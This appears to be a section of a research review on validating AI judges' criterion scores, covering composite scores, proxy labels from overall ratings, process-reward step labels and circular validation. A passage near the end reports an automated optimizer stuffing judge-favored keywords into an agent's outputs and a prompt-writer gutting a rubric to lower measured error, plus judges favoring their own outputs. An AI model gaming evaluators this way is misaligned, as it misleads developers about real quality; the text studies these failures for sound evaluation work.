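Many judges return an overall score along with their criterion scores, and a developer may want to know whether the overall score follows from the criterion scores. Bhat and Varma (2026), in *What makes the whole?*, tested this with four models and three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The criterion scores explained between 75.5 and 93.4 percent of the variance in the judge's own overall score.

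Halo can produce equally high figures even if the judge does not weigh the criteria to reach its verdict. Suppose each of four criterion scores is the judge's general impression plus unrelated noise, and correlates 0.8 with that impression. The average of the four would explain 88 percent of the variance in the impression, although none of the scores contains any information specific to its criterion.

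Bhat and Varma's other tests count against the natural conclusion. They ranked the criteria by their apparent importance to each judge and compared that order with the human one. Kendall's tau was between −0.07 and 0.20. With five criteria there are ten pairs, so a tau of 0.20 would mean the judge and the humans agreed on the order of six pairs and disagreed on four. They also degraded chosen traits in the texts and found that an overall score can be easy to rebuild from the criterion scores yet insensitive to the degraded trait.

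The structure of the rubric explained 38.4 percent of the variance in how judges combined criteria, compared with 2.2 percent for the choice of model. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of judges that work through checklists, also found that the rubric mattered more than the judge. A developer who rewrites the rubric should therefore validate the composite again, even if the model stays the same.

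Criterion scores sometimes explain little of the overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), they explained less than 10 percent of the variance in one judge's overall verdicts.

### Composites against a single overall score

A developer who only wants to predict overall ratings could skip the criteria and have the judge give one overall score. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared the two approaches on 235 human-graded school essays and a set of texts from HarmBench, a collection of chatbot responses to harmful requests. Three people had marked each of these responses for whether the chatbot complied.

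For the single score, the judge read the whole rubric and graded each text in one call. For the composite, another model broke the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimization program chose their weights. The table gives the average error on a normalized scale.

| Judge | Essays, single score | Essays, composite | HarmBench, single score | HarmBench, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
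| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |

The single score had a lower error than the composite in all ten comparisons, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4.1 on the essays. On HarmBench, the composite's error was 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. A weighted sum gives partial credit, which may suit grading an essay better than judging whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request.

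These results don't show that the criterion scores were wrong. The program chose the weights using 85 synthetic examples, which one model wrote and another scored, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted those examples too closely. With bad weights, a composite of accurate scores can agree poorly with the overall rating, and tuned cut-offs can make a composite of inaccurate scores agree well with it. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle separate criteria better.

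A simpler way of splitting the task had mixed results. On 48 biology answers, each with its own list of required points, the judge marked every point as present or absent and added up the marks. This cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, but Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many requirements in one prompt.

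Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, got the opposite result on legal questions. Their judge breaks an answer into claims and checks each one against an expert's reference answer. Precision, $P$, is the share of claims that the reference supports. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's required points that the answer covers. The composite gives recall more weight:

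$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

An answer with four of its six claims supported and three of four required points covered has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.75 and an $F_2$ of 0.73. The $F_2$ composite correlated at 0.78 with the experts' assessments, while a single score from the same model correlated at 0.35.

The comparison favors the composite in two ways. The experts' assessments were themselves $F_2$ scores, calculated from their ratings of precision and recall. Yu and colleagues also gave recall more weight partly because their judge's recall scores had agreed better with the experts, so the human data influenced the formula they were testing.

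The stronger evidence comes from 100 answers for which experts rated precision and recall separately. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 for precision and 0.80 for recall. Unlike the 0.78, these correlations bear directly on the measurement claim, although only one expert rated each answer.

### Better totals from worse parts

Accurate criterion scores can produce an accurate overall score. Li and Ng trained a model to predict an essay's overall score from the human scores for its ten traits, without showing it the essay. Its agreement with the human overall scores (weighted kappa) was 0.82 on topics included in the training data and 0.87 on new topics.

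They then tested essay-scoring models that had to predict the traits as well as the overall score. Agreement on the overall score fell to between 0.28 and 0.34. The trait predictions were also poor, with kappas from 0.04 for thesis clarity to 0.40 for sentence structure. These were specialized models from 2020 to 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current judge would do. The human trait scores also had an advantage, because the annotators scored the traits just before they gave the overall score.

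Li and Ng's results on a larger collection of school essays show that a model can predict overall scores better than another model while predicting most trait scores worse. Two of the models predict an essay's trait scores and then use them to predict its overall score. The first had a kappa of 0.76 on the overall score and the second 0.69, but the second was more accurate on seven of the eight traits, often by a wide margin. On word choice, for example, its kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the first. A developer with only overall ratings would have picked the first model, and students would have received worse feedback on nearly every trait.

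### Judges that agree on the parts but not the winner

Conversely, judges can see much the same qualities in two responses but disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response overall and, in separate calls, decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

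Cao and colleagues set aside two judges whose attribute choices depended heavily on the order of the responses. Among the other 19, pairs of judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute comparisons, and pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent. In one case, the judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and the 18 with a consistent view on insight all found the other more insightful.

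The averages somewhat overstate agreement, because they include only comparisons on which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Across all 21 judges, two judges that chose different winners agreed 66.0 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2 percent of the time on factual accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even perfect agreement would not show that the judges were correct.

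Judges can disagree about the winner without disagreeing about any attribute. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges had definite views on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the weights. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute counted toward a judge's choices. These weights differed between judges but stayed stable when re-estimated on other parts of the data. They then kept the attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, some from people and some from AI models or benchmarks. On pairs not used for fitting, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and agreement rose for all 21 judges. Because only the weights changed, higher overall agreement does not necessarily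 mean that a judge has become better at recognizing clarity or correctness.

The right weights also depend on the data. Longer responses tended to win in one of the 17 datasets and lose in another, so a composite that rewards length could pass validation on the first and fail on the second, even if the judge measures length equally well in both.

### When only the ranking matters

None of this is a problem for a developer who needs only a ranking. A company choosing the best of 40 search systems loses nothing if the "coverage" score really measures topicality. The prediction claim is enough for this purpose, and agreement with a human ranking is the right evidence for it. Even crude measures can be useful for ranking. *Judging the Judges* (2025) found that small models, and a metric that only checks whether an answer contains the expected text, gave a reasonable signal for ranking language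 models on a set of exam questions.

Farzi and Dietz make a similar argument in their 2024 paper. They prioritize agreement between rankings because they want to compare search systems. If the labels were for training data, they would care more about agreement on individual passages, and several competing entries would have been better choices than theirs.

The defense holds only if the systems resemble those in the validation data. Farzi and Dietz warn that the systems in their data all predate 2024 and that newer search systems may themselves use language models. If a judge is more lenient toward text from such systems, its leniency no longer affects every system equally and can change their ranking.

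The results also give a developer little reason to score four criteria separately. With the same small model, a single-prompt judge called UMBRELA reached a correlation of 0.989 on the main dataset, compared with 0.994 for the four-criterion method. That is a tie by Farzi and Dietz's own standard, and the four-criterion method took more than five times as long to run.

Farzi and Dietz also find the separate scores useful because people can read them to see why a passage received its label. The ranking evidence is not enough to validate the scores for this use, because a coverage score can be wrong even when the label is correct.

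## Turning an overall rating into labels for each criterion

If a developer wants to test a judge's accuracy scores but has only overall ratings, they can convert the ratings into accuracy labels. For example, they might label an answer accurate if people rated it highly. Such a label is called a proxy label, and the rule that produces it is a label mapping. The mapping works in the opposite direction from a composite, going from the overall rating to the criteria. Different sets of criterion scores can produce the same overall rating, so every mapping has to assume something the rating doesn't show.

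### Copying the overall rating to every criterion

The simplest rule gives each criterion the same label as the whole answer. This works only when an answer is equally good in every respect, so it mislabels mixed answers, such as one that is accurate but unclear.

Suppose that accuracy and clarity are independent, 80 percent of answers pass on each, and people approve only answers that pass on both. They will approve 64 percent. Another 16 percent are accurate but unclear, and the copying rule labels these inaccurate. A judge that measures accuracy perfectly will therefore agree with the copied labels on only 84 percent of answers. The table compares this judge with two worse ones.

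| What the judge's "accuracy" column contains | Agreement with copied labels | Agreement with true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 84% (kappa 0.62) | 100% (kappa 1) |
| True clarity | 84% (kappa 0.62) | 68% (kappa 0) |
| The overall verdict | 100% (kappa 1) | 84% (kappa 0.62) |

A developer who trusted the copied labels would choose the judge that repeats the overall verdict. They would also see no difference between a judge that rates accuracy perfectly and one that rates clarity but labels it accuracy.

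The problem gets worse as criteria are added. With five independent criteria, each met by 90 percent of answers, people approve 59 percent of answers. A judge that always rates accuracy correctly then agrees with the labels copied from the overall rating on only 69 percent of answers (kappa 0.28). About three quarters of the "inaccurate" labels are wrong, because most rejected answers failed only on other criteria.

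If approval requires a pass on every criterion, a perfect judge's agreement with the copied labels is

$$1 - (p - P)$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that pass on the criterion and $P$ is the share that people approve. This holds whether or not the criteria are independent. When they tend to pass and fail together, $P$ is closer to $p$ and copying does less damage.

On graded scales, the error from using the overall rating as a criterion's label depends on how closely the two correlate. In the HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness correlated 0.94 with correctness and 0.06 with verbosity, so copied helpfulness ratings would be tolerable labels for correctness but useless for verbosity.

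### Crediting high ratings and blaming low ones

A more cautious developer might treat a high overall rating as a pass on every criterion and leave the other answers unlabeled. This works if people approve only answers that pass every criterion, but not if they let strengths make up for weaknesses. For example, of the ten ways that three whole-number scores from 1 to 5 can average exactly 4, three include a 2.

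A good overall result can hide a bad part. In mathematics, for example, a solution can reach the correct final answer despite a flawed step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in each of 3,400 step-by-step solutions written by language models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with a flawed step was 3.5 percent for grade-school problems, 18.8 percent for a set of competition problems, and 32.2 and 51.8 percent for two sets that include Olympiad-level problems.

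A judge that catches hidden failures like these will score worse than one that misses them. Suppose 1,000 highly rated answers include 100 with factual errors that the raters missed or forgave. A judge that flags exactly those 100 will agree with the proxy labels 90 percent of the time, while a judge that passes every answer will agree 100 percent of the time.

A low rating can also provide a label if the developer attributes it to one criterion. This assumes that only one criterion failed and that the developer can tell which. In the five-criterion example, 80 percent of rejected answers failed on exactly one criterion, so the first assumption is fairly safe. But any given criterion failed in only 24 percent of rejected answers, so always choosing accuracy would be wrong about three times in four. Choosing whichever criterion the judge scored lowest doesn't help, because the labels would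 then come from the judge being tested.

People find it hard to locate a fault even when they can see the whole text. The ProcessBench experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics and a reference solution for each problem. On the hardest set, the first three experts agreed on 80.1 percent of the flawless solutions in the final data but on only 47.8 percent of the flawed ones, where they had to name the same first error. Across the whole project, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed.

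### Letting the preferred answer win on every criterion

When people have compared two answers rather than rated them, the equivalent of copying the overall rating to each criterion is to label the preferred answer as better on all of them. This assumes that the preferred answer is no worse than the other on any criterion.

Suppose three criteria are independent, equally weighted and normally distributed, and people prefer the answer with the higher total. The difference between two answers' totals then correlates $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with their difference on any one criterion. For normally distributed differences with correlation $\rho$, the chance that both favor the same answer is

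$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which is about 0.70 here. The preferred answer is better on a given criterion only about 70 percent of the time, and it wins on all three in just a quarter of pairs. A perfect accuracy judge would agree with 70 percent of the proxy labels (kappa 0.39), and a judge that repeated the overall preference would agree with all of them.

With ten criteria, the 70 percent falls to 60. If the three criteria correlate 0.5 with one another, which is within the range Li and Ng found for essay traits, it rises to 80. The rule always gets at least one label wrong when each item in a pair is better on a different criterion. For example, if one of the two workout plans in *JudgeProfile* really was more specific and the other more insightful, the rule would mislabel one of those qualities whichever plan people preferred.

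### Keeping only extreme ratings

Developers can reduce these errors by discarding the middling answers and copying labels only from the best and worst. This assumes that an excellent answer is good in most respects and a terrible one is bad in most. In the three-criterion example, if a developer uses an answer's overall score to label its accuracy as above or below average, the label is correct for 70 percent of all answers and for 88 percent of those in the top and bottom tenths.

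This filtering discards four fifths of the data, including most of the mixed answers, which are the ones that can distinguish an accuracy score from a clarity score. On the remaining answers, a perfect accuracy judge scores 88 percent, and so does a perfect clarity judge whose scores are reported as "accuracy". A judge that repeats the overall verdict still scores 100 percent. The labels are cleaner, but the test is no better at showing which quality the judge has measured.

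### Inferring criterion ratings from written reviews

Text can supply some of the information that an overall rating lacks. *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data* (Wang, Lu and Zhai, 2010), an early statistical version of this idea, used hotel guests' written reviews and overall ratings to estimate how the guests would have rated aspects such as location and cleanliness.

Their program first sorts each review's sentences by aspect. It starts from a few keywords, such as "clean", "dirty" and "smell" for cleanliness, then adds words that often appear in the same sentences and sorts again. It then fits a model with two weighted sums:

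$$s_{di} = \sum_j \beta_{ij} W_{dij} \qquad\qquad r_d \approx \sum_i \alpha_{di}\, s_{di}$$

Here $W_{dij}$ is how often word $j$ occurs in the sentences of review $d$ about aspect $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is how positive that word is for that aspect. The model uses both to infer the aspect rating, $s_{di}$. The weight $\alpha_{di}$ is how much the reviewer cares about the aspect, and $r_d$ is the overall rating, which the model treats as the weighted sum of the aspect ratings plus random noise. If a guest's weights are 0.5 for location, 0.3 for the room and 0.2 for value, and the inferred ratings are 5, 3 and 2, the predicted overall rating is 3.8.

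The program learns the word values and typical weights that best reproduce the overall ratings. For instance, it learned that "walk" and "beach" are good signs for location and that "ok" is a bad sign for a room. Because the cleanliness rating depends only on sentences about cleanliness, the model can't freely swap cleanliness with location, unlike a judge that only has to match overall ratings.

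The model assumes that guests add up aspects in this way and that their words reflect what they think of each. But its word values come from the overall ratings, so if contented guests happen to describe a lobby as spotless, "spotless" can become a sign of a good hotel in general. This is likely to pull the inferred aspect ratings too close to the overall one. For a resort with an overall rating of 4.2, the model inferred 3.8 for rooms and 4.2 for value, while guests had given them 3.1 and 4.7.

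Those figures are available because the travel site TripAdvisor also asked guests to rate seven aspects. Wang and colleagues hid these ratings from the model and used them afterward to check its estimates. Only 780 reviews discussed all seven aspects, so the researchers pooled 108,891 reviews by hotel, for 1,850 hotels, and averaged each hotel's ratings.

They compared their model with four other methods, including one trained on copied overall ratings and one trained on the real aspect ratings. The table gives two correlations with the guests' ratings. The first is higher when a method orders hotels correctly on one aspect, and the second is higher when it orders the aspects correctly within one hotel.

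| Method | Across hotels | Within a hotel |
|---|---|---|
| "Local prediction", an earlier method | 0.783 | 0.136 |
| "Global prediction", from the same earlier work | 0.584 | 0.279 |
| Trained on copied overall ratings | 0.581 | 0.294 |
| Latent aspect rating model | 0.618 | 0.464 |
| Trained on real aspect ratings | 0.673 | 0.557 |

The profile claim depends on the within-hotel correlation, which tests whether the ratings show what a hotel should fix. The latent model beats copying by a wide margin on this measure, but not on the correlation across hotels. Local prediction has the best correlation across hotels and the worst within them, so a developer who checked only the first would choose the method that is worst at identifying what a hotel should fix.

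Average error can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues give the example of a review with true aspect ratings of 3, 4 and 5 and an overall rating of 4. Predicting 4 for every aspect gives a mean squared error of 0.67. Predicting 2, 3 and 4 gives a higher error of 1, even though only this prediction ranks the aspects correctly.

The check provides little evidence of how accurate an inferred rating is for a single review, because the correlations use hotel ratings averaged over about 59 reviews each. The same guests also gave both the overall and aspect ratings, so their general mood may have affected both.

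Later work did not always include such a check. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2018) also treat an overall rating as a weighted sum of inferred aspect ratings in *Aspect-Aware Latent Factor Model*. They tested their model mainly on how well it predicted overall ratings in 19 datasets from Amazon and Yelp, and illustrated the aspects with examples. This supports the claim that the model predicts overall ratings well, but is weak evidence that its aspect ratings are right.

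The method needs text that contains the rater's opinions, as a hotel review does. For model judges, it would suit comments that people write to explain their ratings or preferences. It wouldn't suit the chatbot answers themselves, because they don't contain anyone's opinion of their clarity. In a follow-up, *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis without Aspect Keyword Supervision*, Wang, Lu and Zhai call the need to specify aspects by keywords a major limitation. This limitation matters less for a model judge, because the rubric already names the criteria.

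### Inferring step labels from final answers

The most thorough tests of label mappings come from mathematical reasoning, where researchers train process reward models to score each step of a solution. Human labels for steps are expensive, but final answers are easy to check, so many researchers infer the step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularized one way of deriving step labels from final answers. A language model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that this avoids human labeling of steps, but the labels still depend on the final answer.

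Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four attempts per step, the inferred labels were right 86 percent of the time. More attempts made the labels less accurate, because a model given enough attempts may reach the right answer despite an error.

Inferred labels were less accurate on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared them with human labels from PRM800K, a large collection of labeled solution steps for competition problems. The inferred labels were only 61 to 67 percent accurate, depending on the model. Some wrong steps were labeled correct because the model later corrected itself, and some correct steps were labeled wrong because it later made a mistake. Accuracy rose to between 67 and 71 percent when another model looked for attempts with later corrections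 and discounted them.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team tested how such labels affect the models trained on them. They trained the same model on labels from different sources and gave it two tests. In the first, the model had to find the first error in each ProcessBench solution or report that there was none. This test is scored by F1, which balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. In the second, the model picked the best of eight solutions to a problem, and only the final answer counted.

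| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Final answers, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best result at finding errors, with the least data. On the best-of-eight test, they scored lower than both sets of labels for the new data. The differences were small, and none of the four did better than taking the most common answer among the eight, which scored 66.2 percent. Still, a researcher who ran only the best-of-eight test would have had no reason to pay for human labels.

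Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. The model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2 percent of these, compared with 3.8 percent for the model trained on the Math-Shepherd data. Catching such errors can lower the score when only the final answer counts, and overlooking them carries no penalty.

The human labels covered different solutions from the inferred ones, so those rows differ in more than the source of the labels. The two middle rows use the same solutions, and the labels based on final answers still did worse at finding errors.

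The reversal also occurs when the final outcome is simply copied to every step as its label. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained one model to predict the final outcome at every step and another on human step labels. The first model was worse at finding errors (an F1 of 37.6 against 56.6) but better at choosing solutions (73.9 percent correct against 69.1). The two models were also trained on different data.

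Labels copied from the overall rating can be useful for training if the method allows for their errors. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step correct if the final answer is correct and wrong otherwise. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the same rule and also acknowledges that some steps of a successful solution may be poor. *FreePRM* lets its model assign some probability to a third category, "buffer", when a label looks doubtful, and gives extra weight to the last step because its correctness most closely matches that of the final answer. With a fifth of the training data, these two changes raised the F1 for finding errors from 28.5 to 49.1. With all the data, F1 was 53.0, close to the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels.

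This success doesn't justify validating a judge against copied labels. Sun and colleagues know that their model finds errors because they tested it on ProcessBench, where people had marked the errors. Training can partly average out random mistakes in labels, but in validation the labels are the standard, so a correct judgment counts as an error whenever the label is wrong.

Some evidence also supports training on only the clearest cases. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the final-answer method and a language model agreed on where the first error was. Training on the remaining data, about 40 percent of the total, worked about as well as training on the full set with the language model's labels. One reason, suggested by *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), is that steps counted as correct when only a few of many attempts succeeded act in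 training like wrong steps mislabeled as correct. Dropping such steps seems better than relabeling them, since Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they required more successful attempts before calling a step correct.

### From steps to criteria

The finding most likely to apply to criteria is that labeling the whole correctly doesn't guarantee labeling its parts correctly, especially when the task is difficult. A test that scores only the overall result can also favor a judge that misses faults in the parts.

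Other features of mathematics make it easier to infer labels for steps from a final answer than labels for criteria from an overall rating. A wrong final answer nearly always means that some step is wrong. In ProcessBench, experts found no error in a solution with a wrong answer in less than 1 percent of cases. But a low overall rating might reflect the rater's taste, or a quality that the rubric leaves out. Researchers can also have a model restart a solution from a given step, such as the third, which provides evidence about the steps up to that point. They can't do this with a criterion such as clarity, because it isn't a stage of the answer.

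Criteria are in one respect easier to label than solution steps. Once a solution contains an error, it's debatable whether a later step that correctly builds on it is correct, so ProcessBench marks only the first error. Criteria have no such order, and an answer can be clear whether or not it is accurate. The 61 to 67 percent accuracy that Xie and colleagues found therefore doesn't estimate the accuracy of criterion labels, but it is a reason not to assume that a plausible mapping is accurate.

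### When a mapping is defensible

A mapping is reliable when the developer knows the rule behind the overall rating and that rule is strict. Suppose a compliance team approves a chatbot's reply if it meets every item on a checklist and rejects it otherwise. Any failure the judge reports on an approved reply is then a false alarm, and if the judge passes every item on a rejected reply, it has missed at least one failure. These conclusions don't require guessing which item failed, but they do require that the team checked every item.

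Even these checks would miss a judge that swapped its verdicts on two items, because it would still mark no failures on approved replies and at least one on each rejected reply.

Proxy labels can also reveal gross failures, such as a reversed scale or software that reads a score from the wrong field. In the two-criterion example, a judge that gave random verdicts on accuracy would have a kappa of about 0 against copied labels, and an otherwise perfect judge with a reversed scale would have −0.44. Either result should prompt an investigation. A modest positive kappa is harder to interpret, since even a perfect judge reaches only 0.62 with two criteria and 0.28 with five.

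Agreement can also be suspiciously high. In the two-criterion example, a judge that responded only to accuracy could agree with the copied labels on at most about 84 percent of answers, apart from chance variation in the sample. If a judge's accuracy verdicts agreed on 95 percent, they would have to reflect clarity as well. To calculate this maximum, the developer needs to know how many answers are actually accurate, and can't work that out from the overall ratings.

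## When the labels depend on the model being tested

Validation is circular when a developer tests a judge against labels that depend on the judge itself, on a similar model, or on a shortcut that the judge also takes. Labels copied from overall ratings are often wrong, but they usually come from people with no connection to the judge.

Suppose a judge tends to rate long answers as complete even when they aren't, and the developer gets completeness labels from a second model with the same bias. Of 100 answers, 20 are long but incomplete, and both models label them complete. If both are right about the other 80, the judge matches all 100 labels but is wrong about 20 answers. A judge that rated every answer correctly would match only 80 labels, so circular validation can lead the developer to choose the worse judge.

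### How labels lose their independence

Labels depend most directly on the model being tested when that model, or a closely related one, writes them. Models are lenient toward their own output, even on single criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges give yes-or-no verdicts on instruction-following and programming tasks, where a program can check each verdict. Judges could be over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. A judge that wrongly passed 20 percent of other models' failures would then wrongly pass more than 30 percent of its own. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Labels written by the judge model would probably contain many of the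 same mistakes as its verdicts, so comparing the two would not expose the bias.

This leniency can extend to related models. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge to score chatbots' emotional support from 1 to 10 on each of nine criteria. On "advice restraint" (knowing when not to give advice), the judge scored its own model 1.42 points above the previous version. GPT-5.4 put the gain at 1.00 and GLM-5 at 0.38. Huang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was real but that the judge's bias toward itself accounts for roughly half of the measured gain. That estimate is rough because GLM-5 also found only small changes between other versions of Claude, so it may use a narrower range of scores.

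Labels can also come from how an item was made. A developer might ask a model for one complete answer and one incomplete answer, then label each according to the request. The labels may well be correct. But if the model always makes the incomplete answer shorter, a judge that only counts words will match every label, and the developer will believe the judge can recognize completeness.

Dependence can arise in a third way, when a developer adjusts the rubric or the weights to fit human ratings and later cites the same ratings as evidence. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a rubric on the same 50 labels, and each version's true rate of agreement with people is 70 percent. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will typically appear to agree about 82 percent of the time.

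*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge of code quality that was tuned on 15 software directories. After tuning, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80 percent of them. With the same prompt, it matched 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. If it matched the same 12 of the 15 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. The drop could come from the change of directories or from the change of labeler, because senior engineers had scored the 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate those engineers had labeled the other 39.

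Tuning can even favor a judge that no longer produces scores. In an early version of the same project, an automated prompt-writer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no scores, so the software filled in a 3 for every criterion. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been.

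Finally, the judge may have helped build the system it scores. Another judge in Wahi's work checked whether an AI agent's explanations of problems in contracts matched the reviewers' reasoning. This judge favored certain keywords, so an automated optimizer rewrote the agent's instructions to put them in every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding problems. Even if the judge had agreed with people about the earlier explanations, that agreement would no longer have been evidence about the new ones.

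### Search results scored by their own ranker

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of using one judge both to build and to score a system in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They took the 60 best search systems from a 2024 competition and scored them with UMBRELA, the single-prompt relevance judge that Farzi and Dietz used as a comparison. At first, the judge's ranking of the systems agreed well with the ranking from human labels, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84.

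They then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's relevance grades and scored the new lists with both sets of labels. Twelve systems had an NDCG above 0.95 (1 is perfect) with UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human labels.

| | Original systems | Re-ranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems in a different order | about 8% | 18% |

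Among the top 20 re-ranked systems, tau was only 0.44. A researcher who wants to show that a new system beats the best existing ones needs the top of the ranking to be accurate.

The inflation arises because NDCG rewards a system for putting the highest-graded passages first. If the same grades determine both the order and the score, each system's passages are scored as being in the best possible order even when the grades are wrong, and the system loses points only for high-graded passages it failed to find. Dietz and colleagues compare this to defining relevance as the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

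Re-ranking with UMBRELA also improved the results according to the human labels, so developers have good reason to build such a judge into their systems, but they then need another way to measure the improvement. The same applies to single criteria. If a developer trains a chatbot on a judge's clarity scores, the chatbot's answers may become somewhat clearer while the scores rise much more. People's overall ratings may rise too, which would make the inflated clarity scores look justified.

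The demonstration is close to a worst case, because the ranker and the scorer used the same stored grades. A system with a different prompt or model would share fewer of the scorer's errors. Still, one of the original 60 systems, which contained an LLM evaluator, scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 with the human labels.

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may have found circularity in another competition, where systems write long reports. A report's score is the share of key questions it answers. People normally write the questions, but Li and colleagues had models write them and compared the resulting ranking of 59 systems with the ranking from human-written questions. Tau was 0.734 with questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 0.319 with questions from Llama 3.3. Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible, a report writer that generates its own key questions with Llama, and their scores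 were greatly inflated when the scoring questions also came from Llama.

Li and colleagues blame circularity for most of the drop, but some of their results suggest that Llama's questions were also worse. They noticed that these questions were less tailored to the person asking. On a smaller set with one system per team, which probably contains fewer Crucible systems, tau rose to 0.485 with Llama's questions but was still 0.748 with Claude's. Both models' questions agreed equally well, at 0.505, with the human ranking when people both wrote the questions and checked the reports, although Claude's ordered the top systems better. Nobody has yet run Crucible with Claude, which would be a more direct test because circularity should then inflate Crucible's scores on Claude's questions.

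### Labels that surface features can predict

A judge and its labels can also share a shortcut without sharing a model. To measure how much room a set of labels leaves for this, Chen and colleagues define its validation power:

$$\text{validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

Here $a_{\text{human}}$ is the human ceiling, meaning how well people can agree with the labels, and $a_{\text{surface}}$ is the best agreement from a few simple predictors that cannot understand the text. These predictors use features such as length, punctuation, formatting, short character strings and the number of hedging words.

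Suppose people agree with the labels on 80 percent of pairs of answers, and a surface predictor, which ignores what the answers mean, agrees on 67 percent. The gap is 13 percentage points, or 0.26 after correcting both figures for chance, as Chen and colleagues do. A judge that agrees on 70 percent does only 3 points better than the surface predictor, though it does 20 points better than guessing. If the gap between people and the surface predictor is near zero, even excellent agreement with the labels is no evidence that the judge recognizes quality.

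Chen and colleagues tested five public label sets, four of which contain pairs of answers. Most of the labels come from the role the dataset's builders gave each answer when they put the pair together, such as the good or the bad answer, but the labels in MT-Bench come from human votes.

| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs a surface predictor got right |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 54.7% |
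| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| A set about overclaiming in science | Role in the pair | 99.6% |

The last row shows how bad labels based on generation can be. A judge could match nearly every label in that set without considering whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. But this is one case, and some of the same researchers built the dataset.

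RewardBench shows that controlling for an obvious shortcut can create another. To stop longer answers from winning, it required the better answer in each pair to be the same length as the other or shorter. But according to Chen and colleagues, always choosing the shorter answer gives the right label for 59.7 percent of pairs. RM-Bench did better by including every pair in three different styles, so style alone reveals little about which answer is better.

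The result for MT-Bench is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface features than labels based on an answer's role, but among the public sets the votes were easier to predict. They suggest that their account of the problem may be incomplete, or that people's preferences on this task may be largely about length, and they cannot tell which. If voters do prefer longer answers, a judge that rewards length predicts their votes legitimately, but it would still be wrong to report its score as accuracy.

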